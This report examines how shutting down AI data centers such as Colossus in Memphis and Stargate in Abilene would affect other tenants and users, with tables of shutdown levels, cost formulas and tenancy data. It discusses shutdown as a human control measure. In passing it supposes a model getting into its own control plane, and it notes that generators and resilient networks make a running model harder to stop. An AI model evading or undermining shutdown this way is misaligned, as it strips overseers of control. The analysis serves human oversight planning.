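# Dedicated AI Campuses and Shared Cloud Regions: What Shutting Each One Down Would Break

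## Dedicated sites, shared regions and the ways to shut them down

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run in data centers, which are large buildings that house computers and the equipment to power and cool them. The companies that make the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, need so many specialised chips that builders now put up whole sites for AI alone. Other AI work runs in ordinary cloud data centers, where the same provider also rents computers to banks, hospitals, shops and government offices.

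Cutting the power to a data hall stops everything running in it, so the effect depends on who shares the hall. If every machine runs a single company's AI model, the operator can stop the model without shutting down anyone else's machines. If half the machines run the model and the rest do other work, including a bank's card payments, cutting the power stops the payments too. The bank's customers then can't pay by card, whether the operator acted because the model was behaving dangerously, because an intruder had taken control of it, or because a court had ordered the stop.

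Collateral damage is the loss that a shutdown causes to people and organisations other than the AI system and its developer. How much of it does a separate site prevent?

### The basic terms

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. It can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished run from which it can resume after a stop. If the power suddenly fails, the developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint, plus the time the chips sit idle. Inference means running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks, and stopping it affects users within seconds. The same chips can often do both, so an operator can switch a training hall to inference without any change visible from outside the site.

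A cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google owns computers and rents them out over the internet. A tenant is a customer whose work runs on hardware, or in a building, that someone else owns. On a multi-tenant site, many unrelated customers share servers, halls, networks or management software. The provider groups its data centers in one area into a region, which it sells as a single location. A region usually contains several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers with their own power and cooling. The provider intends the zones to fail independently. A careful customer keeps a second copy of its service in another zone or region and moves the work there if the first copy stops, a process called failover.

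The control plane is the software a provider uses to start, stop and connect customers' machines and to bill for them. When a customer requests a new machine, the control plane checks the account, finds a server with room, connects the machine to the right network and storage, and starts billing. If the control plane fails, machines that are already running can often continue for a while, but nobody can start new ones. Failover frequently depends on starting new machines, so a control plane fault can block it when customers need it.

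### What "dedicated" can mean

A dedicated campus consists of one or more neighbouring buildings whose computing hardware serves only AI work, for one or a few AI companies. How dedicated a site is depends on who owns the land, the building and the chips, who uses the chips, and whether the network, storage and control plane serve anyone else. A single site can be dedicated in some of these respects and shared in others.

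The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public dataset of AI data centers. A copy that Globaia (2026) made on 4 September 2026 includes many sites where one company owns the chips and another uses them. In Denton, Texas, the landlord is Core Scientific, which has been converting Bitcoin-mining buildings into AI halls. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, owns the hardware inside, and the likely user is OpenAI. So three companies have a say over the same machines, although only one of them runs models there. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI owns the chips and Anthropic rents all of them. Most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*.

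A company can also have its chips to itself and still share the building. SpaceXAI has about 12,400 chips in an Atlanta building that carries the name of QTS, a data-center landlord. Other tenants occupy the rest of the building, and the outdoor cooling plant serves all of them, so the dataset does not attribute the plant to SpaceXAI alone. The other tenants would keep running if power were cut only to SpaceXAI's racks, but not if it were cut to the whole building.

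Several users share the Lake Mariner campus in Barker, New York, although each building may well be dedicated to one of them. Globaia's copy has two separate entries for the same street address. Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, leases two buildings with 58 megawatts (MW) of IT power, which is the electrical capacity of the computing hardware without the cooling. Anthropic is the likely user of another building, with 42 MW, and two larger ones are due to follow. The site's operator, TeraWulf, also had 245 MW of Bitcoin mining in service there at the end of September 2025.

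Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, has four working buildings. Microsoft uses the chips in them, and OpenAI probably does too. The effects of a shutdown would depend mainly on how the two companies divide the site, but the entry doesn't show whether they do so by building, by hall or by server.

The network, storage and control plane are the hardest layers to see from outside. Three buildings on the Indonesian island of Batam count as one AI data center in the dataset, and Oracle probably owns the chips in them. The evidence for when the first two opened is Oracle's announcement that a new cloud region, Indonesia North (Batam), was available to customers. So this AI data center also seems to be part of an ordinary cloud region, with whatever shared software such a region needs.

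### Where a cut can fall

Anyone shutting down a model has to decide how much else to shut down with it. The table lists the options from the narrowest shutdown to the widest. It describes the usual arrangement, and contracts at a particular site may differ.

| Level | Who can make the cut | Who else goes down |
|---|---|---|
| Job: one training run, or one model's service | The AI company; the cloud provider too, if it can tell which job is which | The users of that model |
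| Customer account: everything one customer runs with a provider | The provider, through its control plane | The customer's other products and the people who rely on them |
| Rack or hall: one cabinet or one room of servers | The operator's staff, on site or through remote power controls | Every tenant with a machine there |
| Building | The landlord or operator; the fire service in an emergency | Every tenant under that roof |
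| Campus: all neighbouring buildings on a site | The operator, or the electricity company at the site's substation | Every tenant on the site, and services elsewhere that use its storage or network links |
| Region | The cloud provider, possibly on a government's order | Every customer in the region, and outside services that depend on it |
| Power feeder: one supply line | The electricity company or the grid operator | Everyone else on the line, including homes and factories that have no dealings with the data center |

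The list is ordered only roughly by size. Closing a customer account affects one customer but can affect machines on several continents, and a power feeder may supply only part of a region. Cutting the feeder comes last because it is the only option that cuts off whoever is on an electrical line, which can include people who have never rented a computer.

Cutting the feeder to a large AI site may affect the neighbours less than the table suggests. Such a site almost always has a substation close by, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, and the line into it may serve nobody else. But data centers also have backup generators, usually diesel, and builders often size them to carry the full peak load, although this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Some sites also have their own gas turbines. If an electricity company opens the breaker, the model may keep running until the fuel runs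 out, unless somebody on site keeps the generators off.

More precise shutdowns also require more trust in software. To end one job or close one account, the operator needs working software and confidence that it will carry out commands. If an intruder, or the model itself, may have got into the control plane, a careful operator will want a cut that people can make by hand, to a whole hall, building or campus. In a shared region, each wider cut affects more bystanders. On a campus used by only one company, all three cuts affect the same tenant, so the operator can widen the cut without affecting bystanders until it extends beyond the campus. The main benefit of physical separation seems to be that these broad cuts affect fewer bystanders, though it does not improve the narrow ones.

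### A rough sum for the damage

A simple formula helps to keep the parts of the problem apart. It is an illustration only, and nobody should use it to price a real outage:

collateral damage = the sum, over everyone else inside the cut, of (loss per hour × hours × share that cannot fail over)

"Everyone else inside the cut" means every tenant whose machines stop, except the AI developer. The last term is the share of a tenant's service that has nowhere else to run. It is near 0 for a tenant with a complete, tested copy elsewhere and 1 for a tenant with no copy.

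As an invented example, suppose an operator shuts a hall for ten hours. A single-user hall has no other users, so the sum over other users is zero.

The mixed hall has three kinds of neighbour, each of which would lose money in a ten-hour shutdown. The bank would lose $2 million an hour with its payments down, but it has a second site and only 5% of its traffic fails to move, so its loss would be $1 million (2,000,000 × 10 × 0.05). A hospital group would lose $100,000 an hour, and 40% of its systems have no copy elsewhere, so it would lose $400,000 (100,000 × 10 × 0.4). Two hundred small web shops would lose $500 an hour each, and 90% of their business cannot move elsewhere, so together they would lose $900,000 (200 × 500 × 10 × 0.9). The total loss would be $2.3 million. The shops would lose nearly as much as the bank, although the bank has twenty times as much at stake per hour, because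 they did not pay for a second copy as the bank did.

If the cut covers the whole region instead of one hall, and the bank and the others keep their second copies in another zone of that region, those copies go down too. Every share rises to 1, and the same three kinds of neighbour lose $20 million, $1 million and $1 million, or $22 million in all, before counting anyone in the region's other halls. The terms are therefore not independent, because a wider cut adds victims and also removes the protection of those already affected.

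The formula is crude in other ways. Loss does not grow evenly with time. A shop may be able to recover an hour's missed orders the same evening, while a hospital that can work on paper for two hours may be in serious trouble after ten. Some losses, such as a delayed operation, should not be measured in dollars. The failover share is a guess until somebody tests the failover.

The zero for the single-user hall deserves the most suspicion, because the sum covers only those with machines inside the cut. It leaves out three kinds of loss:

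- The AI's own users lose the model, whether they are programmers in the middle of a job or a clinic that has come to rely on it for its notes.
- The power grid has to absorb the sudden disappearance of a very large customer, and a disturbance there can reach households.
- Remote services may depend on the site from far away. A shop's support chat can run on a server in another country and send every question to the model, and the developer may keep a login system in the hall that its other data centers need.

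None of these people rent space in the hall, and a wall around the campus protects none of them.

### What public data can show

To apply this to the real world, one would want a list of every site that runs AI and everyone who has machines there, but no such public list exists. The closest is Epoch AI's dataset, which in late November 2026 tracked 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is about 11 GW. The 16 September update of Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had put the coverage at 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December Epoch AI had raised the estimate to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

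Researchers find a site through company announcements, news reports or satellite pictures, then look for cooling equipment, rows of generators and a substation. Air-quality permits give the number and size of the generators. A statistical model estimates cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans. Epoch AI then estimates IT power by multiplying the capacity of one cooling unit by the number of units and dividing by an allowance for heat that does not come from the computers. Where a company has disclosed its chips, a better method is to multiply the number of chips by the power each one needs, including its share of the server's power, and add 14% for other IT equipment. Compute is given in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

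The power estimates are good enough to rank sites but too rough for fine comparisons. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Rankings also change quickly. That report, from 6 November, placed Colossus 2 in Memphis second, with 946 MW, and the late-November table placed it first, with 1,246 MW.

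The limits are more serious for the question of bystanders. Overhead images show a building's fans, which indicate how much heat it gives off but not whose machines produce it. Epoch AI warns that owners may partition a site across users, and its methodology adds that it sometimes knows neither who uses a site nor what portion they use, because the contracts are often secret. It records the owner of the chips and, where it can, the users. The dataset counts only AI chips and does not set out to record whether the same building also holds ordinary servers, such as those running payroll or patient records.

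The notes on a site occasionally mention capacity that isn't used for AI. For Amazon's campuses in New Albany, Ohio, Globaia's copy counts only about 44% of the IT power as AI, a share that Epoch's researchers worked out from the types of machine Amazon offers there. They counted 213 MW of AI computing, which implies roughly 270 MW of other computing at the same campuses. The notes on a site near Phoenix owned by the landlord Stream mention a "non AI building" beside the AI ones. These remarks are incidental, so a site whose notes don't include one may still have non-AI capacity.

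Epoch AI defines an AI data center as a group of nearby buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, that run AI chips and have a common hardware owner or operator. The buildings need not share a network. Shutting down one Epoch entry can therefore take several separate cuts, as it would at New Albany, which has three campuses. Two entries can also be behind the same gate, as at Lake Mariner.

One can count users, subject to those cautions. The table covers the 61 sites in Globaia's copy with the smallest planned size and gives the compute in service on 4 September 2026.

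| Named users | Sites | Compute in service (H100-equivalents) | Share of all compute in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41 | 5.09 million | 37% |
| Several | 1 | 0.21 million | 1% |
| None | 19 | 2.46 million | 18% |
| Larger sites, outside the count | – | 6.18 million | 44% |

Most of the counted compute is at sites where the dataset names only one user, which is some evidence against sharing but doesn't prove that a site has a single tenant. The dataset marks the user as "speculative" at 16 of these 41 sites, and those 16 hold 2.08 million of the 5.09 million H100-equivalents. Meta uses about two thirds of the rest, on its own chips at 13 sites. At three other sites the named user is Microsoft, a cloud provider that may pass the capacity on to its own customers.

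The 19 sites without a named user are also the ones most likely to be shared. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which sell cloud services to the public, own the chips at 11 of them, though Oracle's ownership is only probable. Six more belong to landlords such as QTS, and the owner of the chips there is also unknown. Three neighbouring QTS campuses in Sandston, Virginia, had a combined 562 MW in service with no recorded user.

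The larger sites could shift the balance either way, since a single contract there counts as much as a dozen small ones. The five largest by compute in late November were Colossus 2, Stargate in Abilene, Amazon's New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta. Epoch AI estimated their combined compute at about 4.85 million H100-equivalents. The site names in the dataset link OpenAI to Abilene and Anthropic to New Carlisle, but a site's name is weaker evidence than a contract.

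The selection also favors dedicated AI sites. Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later, to catch buildings designed for AI, and it finds small sites harder to spot. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans on the outside and isn't covered by the cooling model, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Older cloud buildings with a few AI halls among the ordinary ones are therefore the most likely to be missing, and shutting them down would do the most harm to bystanders. The share of the world's AI that runs on fully separate sites is probably lower than the table suggests, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

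## Colossus in Memphis: one company's cluster, now rented to rivals

Colossus, a pair of data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, holds only AI hardware but has several tenants. Elon Musk's AI company xAI began building the centers in 2024 for its own model, Grok. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in early 2026 and now runs it as SpaceXAI. Within months of the purchase, SpaceX was renting much of the hardware to companies whose models compete with Grok.

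### Two sites in two years

xAI put Colossus 1 into the shell of an old factory and had the first cluster working after 122 days, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus that SpaceX filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 3 June 2026. By the industry benchmark that SpaceX cites, a 100 MW data center on open land takes about two years. On Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 the following February. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* put it at 276,000, with 340 MW of IT power.

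xAI added the chips in stages, and they come from more than one generation. The investment newsletter Robonomics, in *SpaceX*, assumes 150,000 H100s, 50,000 of the slightly newer H200s and 30,000 GB200s, which belong to Nvidia's later Blackwell generation.

Colossus 2 is larger and more uniform. Builders began clearing land in February 2025, and the first cluster took 91 days to bring online. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) traces the site's growth, partly using chip numbers from SpaceX's prospectus. The late-November row in the table comes from Epoch AI's main dataset page.

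| Date | Chips added | Total IT power | Total compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 110,000 GB200s | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | About 110,000 GB300s | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | At least 220,000 GB300s | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Late November 2026 | – | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| February 2027 (projected in August 2026) | – | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

Epoch AI raised its estimate by 300 MW in November, nearly the capacity of Colossus 1. SpaceX probably installed some of that before November. It had reported 1.7 GW of nameplate compute capacity for 30 September, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, while Epoch AI's figures for the two Colossus sites came to about 1.3 GW. SpaceX may count capacity differently or include other sites, but Epoch AI's estimate also relies on satellite images and can easily lag behind such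 fast construction.

### Why Colossus 1 changed hands

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it was renting all of Colossus 1, three months after Musk had called the company "evil". Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* puts the deal at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

One reason for the rental seems to have been that xAI could not get Colossus 1 to work well with its newer sites. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of slow connections to two other campuses more than 10 miles (16 km) away, ageing network equipment and a mismatch between chip generations.

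These faults matter most in training. Each chip in a large run processes a share of the data, and all the chips must combine their results before any can start the next step, so the slowest chip or link delays all the others. Inference is less affected because each running copy of a finished model needs only a small group of chips and can answer requests without waiting for other copies. A site that is awkward for training can therefore still be good for serving users.

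Constantin rejects the idea that SpaceX simply had chips to spare, but that idea is compatible with Colossus 1 being a poor place to train the next Grok. If it was, its remaining use was to serve the current Grok, which had too few users to fill it. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, cites an analyst's estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was heading for more than $40 billion. Axios repeats a report that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' potential, although either inefficient software or weak demand could explain such a low figure. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes a post in which Musk gave his own explanation, that training had already moved to Colossus 2.

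Anthropic had the opposite problem. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, compared with the 10 times the company had planned for. Anthropic had been limiting how much customers could use Claude, so it probably wanted Colossus 1 more for inference than for training.

The handover may have led xAI to retire models that its customers were using. The night before the announcement, xAI told customers that it would retire Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models on 15 May. One developer complained that they had just spent time and money moving to Grok 4.1 Fast. Willison wonders whether xAI had been running those models on Colossus 1, which would explain the hurry, but he has no evidence beyond the timing.

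### Who runs models in Colossus 2

At first SpaceXAI seemed to be keeping Colossus 2 for itself. Later in May Anthropic took part of that site too, according to a post by its co-founder Tom Brown, reported by Verdict. SpaceX's June prospectus puts Anthropic's share at about 325,000 chips across the two sites. If about 220,000 of those are in Colossus 1, about 105,000 are in Colossus 2, roughly a quarter of the 440,000 that SpaceXAI had installed there by June.

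Epoch AI's August page lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor as the users of Colossus 2. SpaceXAI was training Grok 5 there in June. Cursor, which makes a program that helps people write software, got its chips through an April 2026 agreement that also gave SpaceX an option to buy the company. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that SpaceX has since signed a merger agreement with Cursor. This makes Cursor less of an outsider than Anthropic.

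It is less clear where Google's rented chips are. Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. The Next Web calls this "the second Colossus deal", and Robonomics counts the chips as part of Colossus 2. In the passage of its filing that Robonomics quotes, SpaceX promises Google "access to compute capacity" but names no site, whereas the filing's description of the Anthropic deal names both Colossus sites.

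Colossus 2 is still the most likely location for the chips in Google's deal with SpaceX, because Anthropic had all of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 had most of the newer chips. But the Bloomberg report mentions two campuses besides Colossus 1, and Google's chips could be at either. Epoch AI did not list Google as a user in August, but this is weak evidence because SpaceX was still delivering the capacity. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, says that Google's payments depended on SpaceX delivering all 110,000 chips by 30 September, and that Google could cancel or take fewer before then. Google described the deal as bridge capacity for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, so these chips too are probably for inference.

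Reflection AI, an American developer of openly available models, became another customer in the summer. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, puts its rent at $150 million a month through 2029. Robonomics says that Reflection is renting GB300s, the type that makes up most of Colossus 2, but does not name the site.

Anthropic's share has probably grown a good deal since June. In October it reported that its monthly payments to SpaceX would rise from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion. The extra $1.85 billion would rent about 220,000 more chips at the price per chip that Google agreed to, or about 480,000 at Anthropic's own average price in June, which included the older chips in Colossus 1. Neither Cape Fear Advisors nor IBTimes UK gives a chip count or a site for the new capacity. If even the smaller number of chips were in Colossus 2, which xAI built for Grok, Anthropic would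 have more than half of the compute there.

### How soon SpaceX can take the chips back

The terms for ending Anthropic's lease changed repeatedly during 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the first prospectus, and Reuters reported Musk's version eight days later.

| Source of the terms | When either side may first give notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first prospectus, 20 May | At any time | 90 days after notice |
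| Musk on X, 28 May | After a 180-day lease | 90 days after notice |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, 3 June | After the first three months | About early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | Early April and late May 2027 |

Both of SpaceX's versions also include payments through May 2029, so the agreements look like three-year contracts with an early exit. Musk's 180 days may combine the three months in the June prospectus with the 90 days of notice, as Robonomics reads them. Taken literally, his words mean a longer commitment, because the notice period would begin only after the 180 days. He added that SpaceX had asked for the short term, that it would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", and that it might need the chips back if compute became very scarce.

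Counting from the announcement on 6 May, the 180 days ended on 2 November, and Anthropic kept the chips. By then the two companies had amended their agreements, which now cover spending of up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029 and include the new notice dates in the table. On 18 November Musk said Anthropic was "extremely likely" to keep renting and would probably want another 10 GW, though IBTimes UK points out that Anthropic has announced no such order.

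The notice periods are commercial terms and would be of little help in an emergency, because an operator that wants to stop a dangerous model can't wait 90 days. Musk claimed the power to act faster. Soon after the deal became public, he wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

It is not publicly known whether the contract includes that right, which Roytburg notes was missing from the press release. SpaceX's summary of the agreements in the June prospectus mentions the 90 days' notice but not harm to humanity. When SEC staff asked why SpaceX had not filed the contracts themselves, it replied that it didn't have to, partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and SpaceX could easily find other customers for the chips. Without the full text, outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX may also suspend the service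 immediately, as many cloud contracts allow.

SpaceX owns and operates the site, so its staff can switch off the machines regardless of the contract. The missing clause matters more for what happens afterwards, because the contract would decide whether SpaceX owed Anthropic money. The prospect of a large claim could make a manager hesitate, and so could the loss of rent. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

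SpaceX also has a motive to cut off Anthropic too readily, because Claude competes with Grok. Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm to humanity, and calls this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. If an outside body made that decision using published criteria, the threat of a cutoff would be more credible as a safety measure and less useful against a competitor.

Reclaiming the chips also would not stop Claude altogether. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Amazon sites at New Carlisle, Madison and Ridgeland as well. Anthropic would lose capacity in Memphis but could keep running the same model elsewhere, unless the companies operating those sites acted too.

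### What a campus-wide cut would stop

Suppose SpaceXAI has to stop a Grok 5 training run in Colossus 2 but no longer trusts its own software to end the job, so its staff cut power to the whole campus. This stops Grok 5, but also every copy of Claude running there, Cursor's work, and perhaps Google's and Reflection AI's. These other companies had no part in the problem, so their losses are collateral damage, even though everything on the site is AI.

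Rent gives a rough idea of what tenants would lose in an outage. Google's $920 million a month comes to about $1.3 million an hour, so a ten-hour outage would take away nearly $13 million of computing, if the chips it rents are in Memphis. Anthropic's October terms come to about $4.2 million an hour for everything it rents from SpaceX. Failover would reduce these losses, but a tenant without it might lose more than the rent, since it presumably hoped to profit from the chips.

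Colossus 1 is now the simpler site to shut down. xAI once kept it for Grok, but Anthropic, a rival, now rents the whole site, so a shutdown would stop only Anthropic's work. Colossus 2 has gone from one user to at least three because SpaceX rented it out in parts.

Who counts as a bystander also depends on the purpose of the shutdown. If a government ordered every large training run to stop, Grok's training would be a target, and so would any large run that Anthropic had in the same building. A tenant that was only using its computers to answer customers' questions would still be a bystander.

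SpaceXAI could protect the other tenants by giving each its own building, or at least its own hall and power supply. Colossus 2 had two working buildings in the summer of 2026, with a third due in early 2027. The public can't tell whether Grok shares a hall with Claude. Even separate halls might share a power supply, since Measured AI reports in *xAI's Colossus Cluster* that two of the three Colossus buildings it describes run on a private gas plant instead of the grid.

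Keeping the tenants apart would also limit SpaceX's ability to move capacity between outside customers and its own projects, a flexibility it stresses to investors in its prospectus. Each move changes whose model runs in which hall, so an emergency plan based on last month's assignments could cut off the wrong tenant. Musk has said he would be surprised if SpaceX brought less than 13 GW of compute online by the end of 2027, and the company expects to sign more contracts of this kind, which will make an up-to-date record of the assignments more important.

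Colossus appears to have no ordinary cloud customers, such as banks or hospitals, renting servers there, and it may well stay that way. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that governments and large companies choose data centers partly for their location and for what happens if something fails, and that one huge site in Memphis can't match Amazon's worldwide network. AI developers desperate for chips care less about these things. Some ordinary users would still notice a shutdown, because about 117 million people a month were using Grok's features on Grok and on Musk's social network X in March 2026, and SpaceXAI was expected to keep running its models from Colossus 2.

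SpaceXAI also has a cluster in Atlanta, in a QTS building shared with tenants that may have nothing to do with AI. Globaia's copy of the Epoch AI data lists the cluster at 17.3 MW and about 11,470 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the compute in Colossus 2. Cutting power to the whole building would stop very little AI and could take unrelated businesses offline. The operator still could not safely ignore the cluster, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. SpaceXAI could shut down everything in Memphis and still have enough capacity in Atlanta to run a copy of Grok.

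## Stargate in Abilene: one customer on an Oracle site

OpenAI is the only named user of its flagship site in Abilene, Texas, so a shutdown there should be simpler than at Colossus 2. The Abilene site is the first in Stargate, a $500 billion data-center project by the cloud provider Oracle, the investment company SoftBank and OpenAI. But OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the chips there, and several other companies could stop its work at the site.

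### Who could switch it off

Tom's Hardware reports that Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, developed the site's eight buildings on the Clean Campus of Lancium, which prepares land and power for large electricity users. According to The Decoder, Oracle leased all eight for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their only user.

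Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* gives Crusoe as the operator of the site and Oracle as the operator of the cloud infrastructure inside. If that is right, Crusoe's staff look after the power and cooling, and Oracle's look after the computers. The contracts aren't public, so nobody outside the companies can say who has the right to order a shutdown. What each could physically do is easier to work out:

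- OpenAI can end its own jobs, as long as its software still obeys.
- Oracle can probably close OpenAI's account or switch off the servers, even if OpenAI has lost control of its own software.
- Crusoe can cut the power or cooling to a building without using Oracle's software or OpenAI's.
- Lancium's power is the least clear. It will manage the energy supply at another Crusoe project in Childress, but it may be only the landowner in Abilene.

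The electricity company could also disconnect the site, although Crusoe has about 360 MW of gas turbines there, enough to power roughly two of the eight buildings.

Oracle has less reason than SpaceX to abuse its position, because it has no frontier model of its own to favor. Its managers also have more reason to hesitate before switching off OpenAI's machines, since a mistake would upset one of the company's most important customers. ServerNews' *Oracle и OpenAI передумали расширять флагманский ИИ ЦОД Stargate в Техасе*, a Russian trade report, says that OpenAI plans to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, and that up to half of it could go to Oracle.

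### Eight buildings, six of them confirmed

Each building has about 103 MW of IT power. All the compute figures in the table are Epoch AI's estimates, but the evidence for the dates varies.

| Date | Buildings in service | Total IT power | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Crusoe's announcement and satellite images |
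| Late December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | A regulatory filing and satellite images |
| Late May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's statement |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Epoch AI's estimate |

Oracle's statement came from Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, on a call with investors. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes him as saying that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW and 75% of the total capacity, had "been delivered to the customer". Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use. His figures imply a total of 824 MW, so Oracle and Epoch AI agree on the final size. Only the delivery date of the last two buildings is in doubt, because Oracle didn't give one.

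Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate that Building 8 would come into service in early November. In March 2026, Building 8 looked much as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 had taken another seven months to come into service, so it added seven months to March. But elsewhere on the same page it dates Building 3 to late May, which is eight months after September. With that date, the same reasoning would put Building 8 in late November.

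Epoch AI has previously listed buildings at this site as operating too early. In mid-April, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings in operation. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was running, the capacity of two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its date for the other two to May.

Oracle's chip deliveries offer another check. Magouyrk said Oracle delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene in its latest quarter, June to August, and that this was 1.9 times the previous quarter's number. The two quarters total about 200,000 chips, just enough for Buildings 3 to 6 at Crusoe's figure of 50,000 per building. To fill the last two by 1 November, Oracle would have had to deliver about 50,000 chips a month, up from 44,000 a month over the summer. That is possible, but it leaves little room for delay. Anyone planning a shutdown should still treat all eight buildings as live, because wrongly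 assuming a building is empty is more dangerous than wrongly assuming it is live.

### What OpenAI runs there

OpenAI said in May 2026 that it trains frontier models in Abilene. That September, Magouyrk told investors that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released, "was trained at our site in Abilene".

The evidence for inference is weaker. Tom's Hardware reported in March 2026 that the first two buildings were running both training and inference, and Converge Digest also mentions early work of both kinds. A fact sheet from the office of Rep. Jodey Arrington of Texas refers only to "OpenAI workloads". OpenAI's split of the chips between training and inference isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much a shutdown would affect people using ChatGPT.

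Converge Digest says all eight buildings share a single network, and Oracle (2025) says its Zettascale10 network design joins chips in several data centers within a radius of two kilometers. One training run could therefore occupy several buildings. If Crusoe cut power to one, the run would stop in the others too, because each chip has to wait for the rest. But OpenAI could then restart the run on the chips that still had power.

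### Ties to the rest of Oracle's cloud

Oracle treats Abilene as part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, the cloud service it also sells to ordinary businesses. It developed the Zettascale10 design for Abilene and now offers it to other customers, but using the same design elsewhere does not connect the sites.

The connections that would matter are in the software around the chips, which logs engineers in, supplies training data, and manages Oracle's servers. It is unknown whether Abilene has its own copies of these systems or relies on one of Oracle's ordinary cloud regions.

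If Abilene relies on a shared cloud region, a fault in that region could stop OpenAI's engineers from logging in. If this happened when they wanted to end a job in an orderly way, staff on site would have to cut the power instead. It would be worse for bystanders if a region relied on Abilene, because shutting down Abilene would then damage services that Oracle's other customers use. This seems less likely, since Oracle has little reason to put shared systems in buildings that it leased for one customer.

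Switches in many networks constantly exchange information to work out the best routes, using software that could fail. OpenAI has removed this possible dependence for traffic between chips in its training network, where the switches follow fixed routes and the sending computer chooses among them. This design doesn't cover logins or storage.

### What a sudden stop costs a training run

OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) explains why large training runs used to be fragile. Each step can involve millions of data transfers, and one slow link can hold up every chip in the run, as at Colossus. A single network fault often crashed the whole job, and engineers had to restart it from a checkpoint.

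OpenAI and five partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, developed a way around this called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC). Engineers can split a chip's single fast connection into eight slower ones, each to a different switch. MRC spreads the pieces of each transfer over hundreds of paths. If a piece goes missing, MRC stops using that path within microseconds and resends the piece on another. When one of the eight connections fails, the chip loses an eighth of its maximum network speed and the job continues. During the training of a recent model, OpenAI's staff restarted four major switches without having to arrange it with the people running the job.

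This reliability also makes a training run harder to stop physically. Unplugging the right cable could once have halted training, but with MRC it would barely slow the run. An operator who can't trust the software therefore has to disconnect a large part of the network or cut the power.

MRC can't save a run from a power cut, because the chips lose everything in their working memory. The cost in computing time is:

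chip-hours lost = chips × (hours since the last checkpoint + hours without power + hours to restart)

OpenAI hasn't said how often it saves checkpoints at Abilene, so the numbers in this example are assumptions. A run uses 100,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every hour. Crusoe cuts the power 45 minutes after the last checkpoint and restores it ten hours later, and the engineers need two more hours to restart the run. The last column shows the cost of the loss at the rent Google agreed to pay SpaceX, which comes to about $11.50 per chip per hour.

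| Part of the loss | Hours | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work to repeat | 0.75 | 75,000 | $0.9 million |
| Power off | 10 | 1,000,000 | $11.5 million |
| Restart | 2 | 200,000 | $2.3 million |
| Total | 12.75 | 1,275,000 | $14.7 million |

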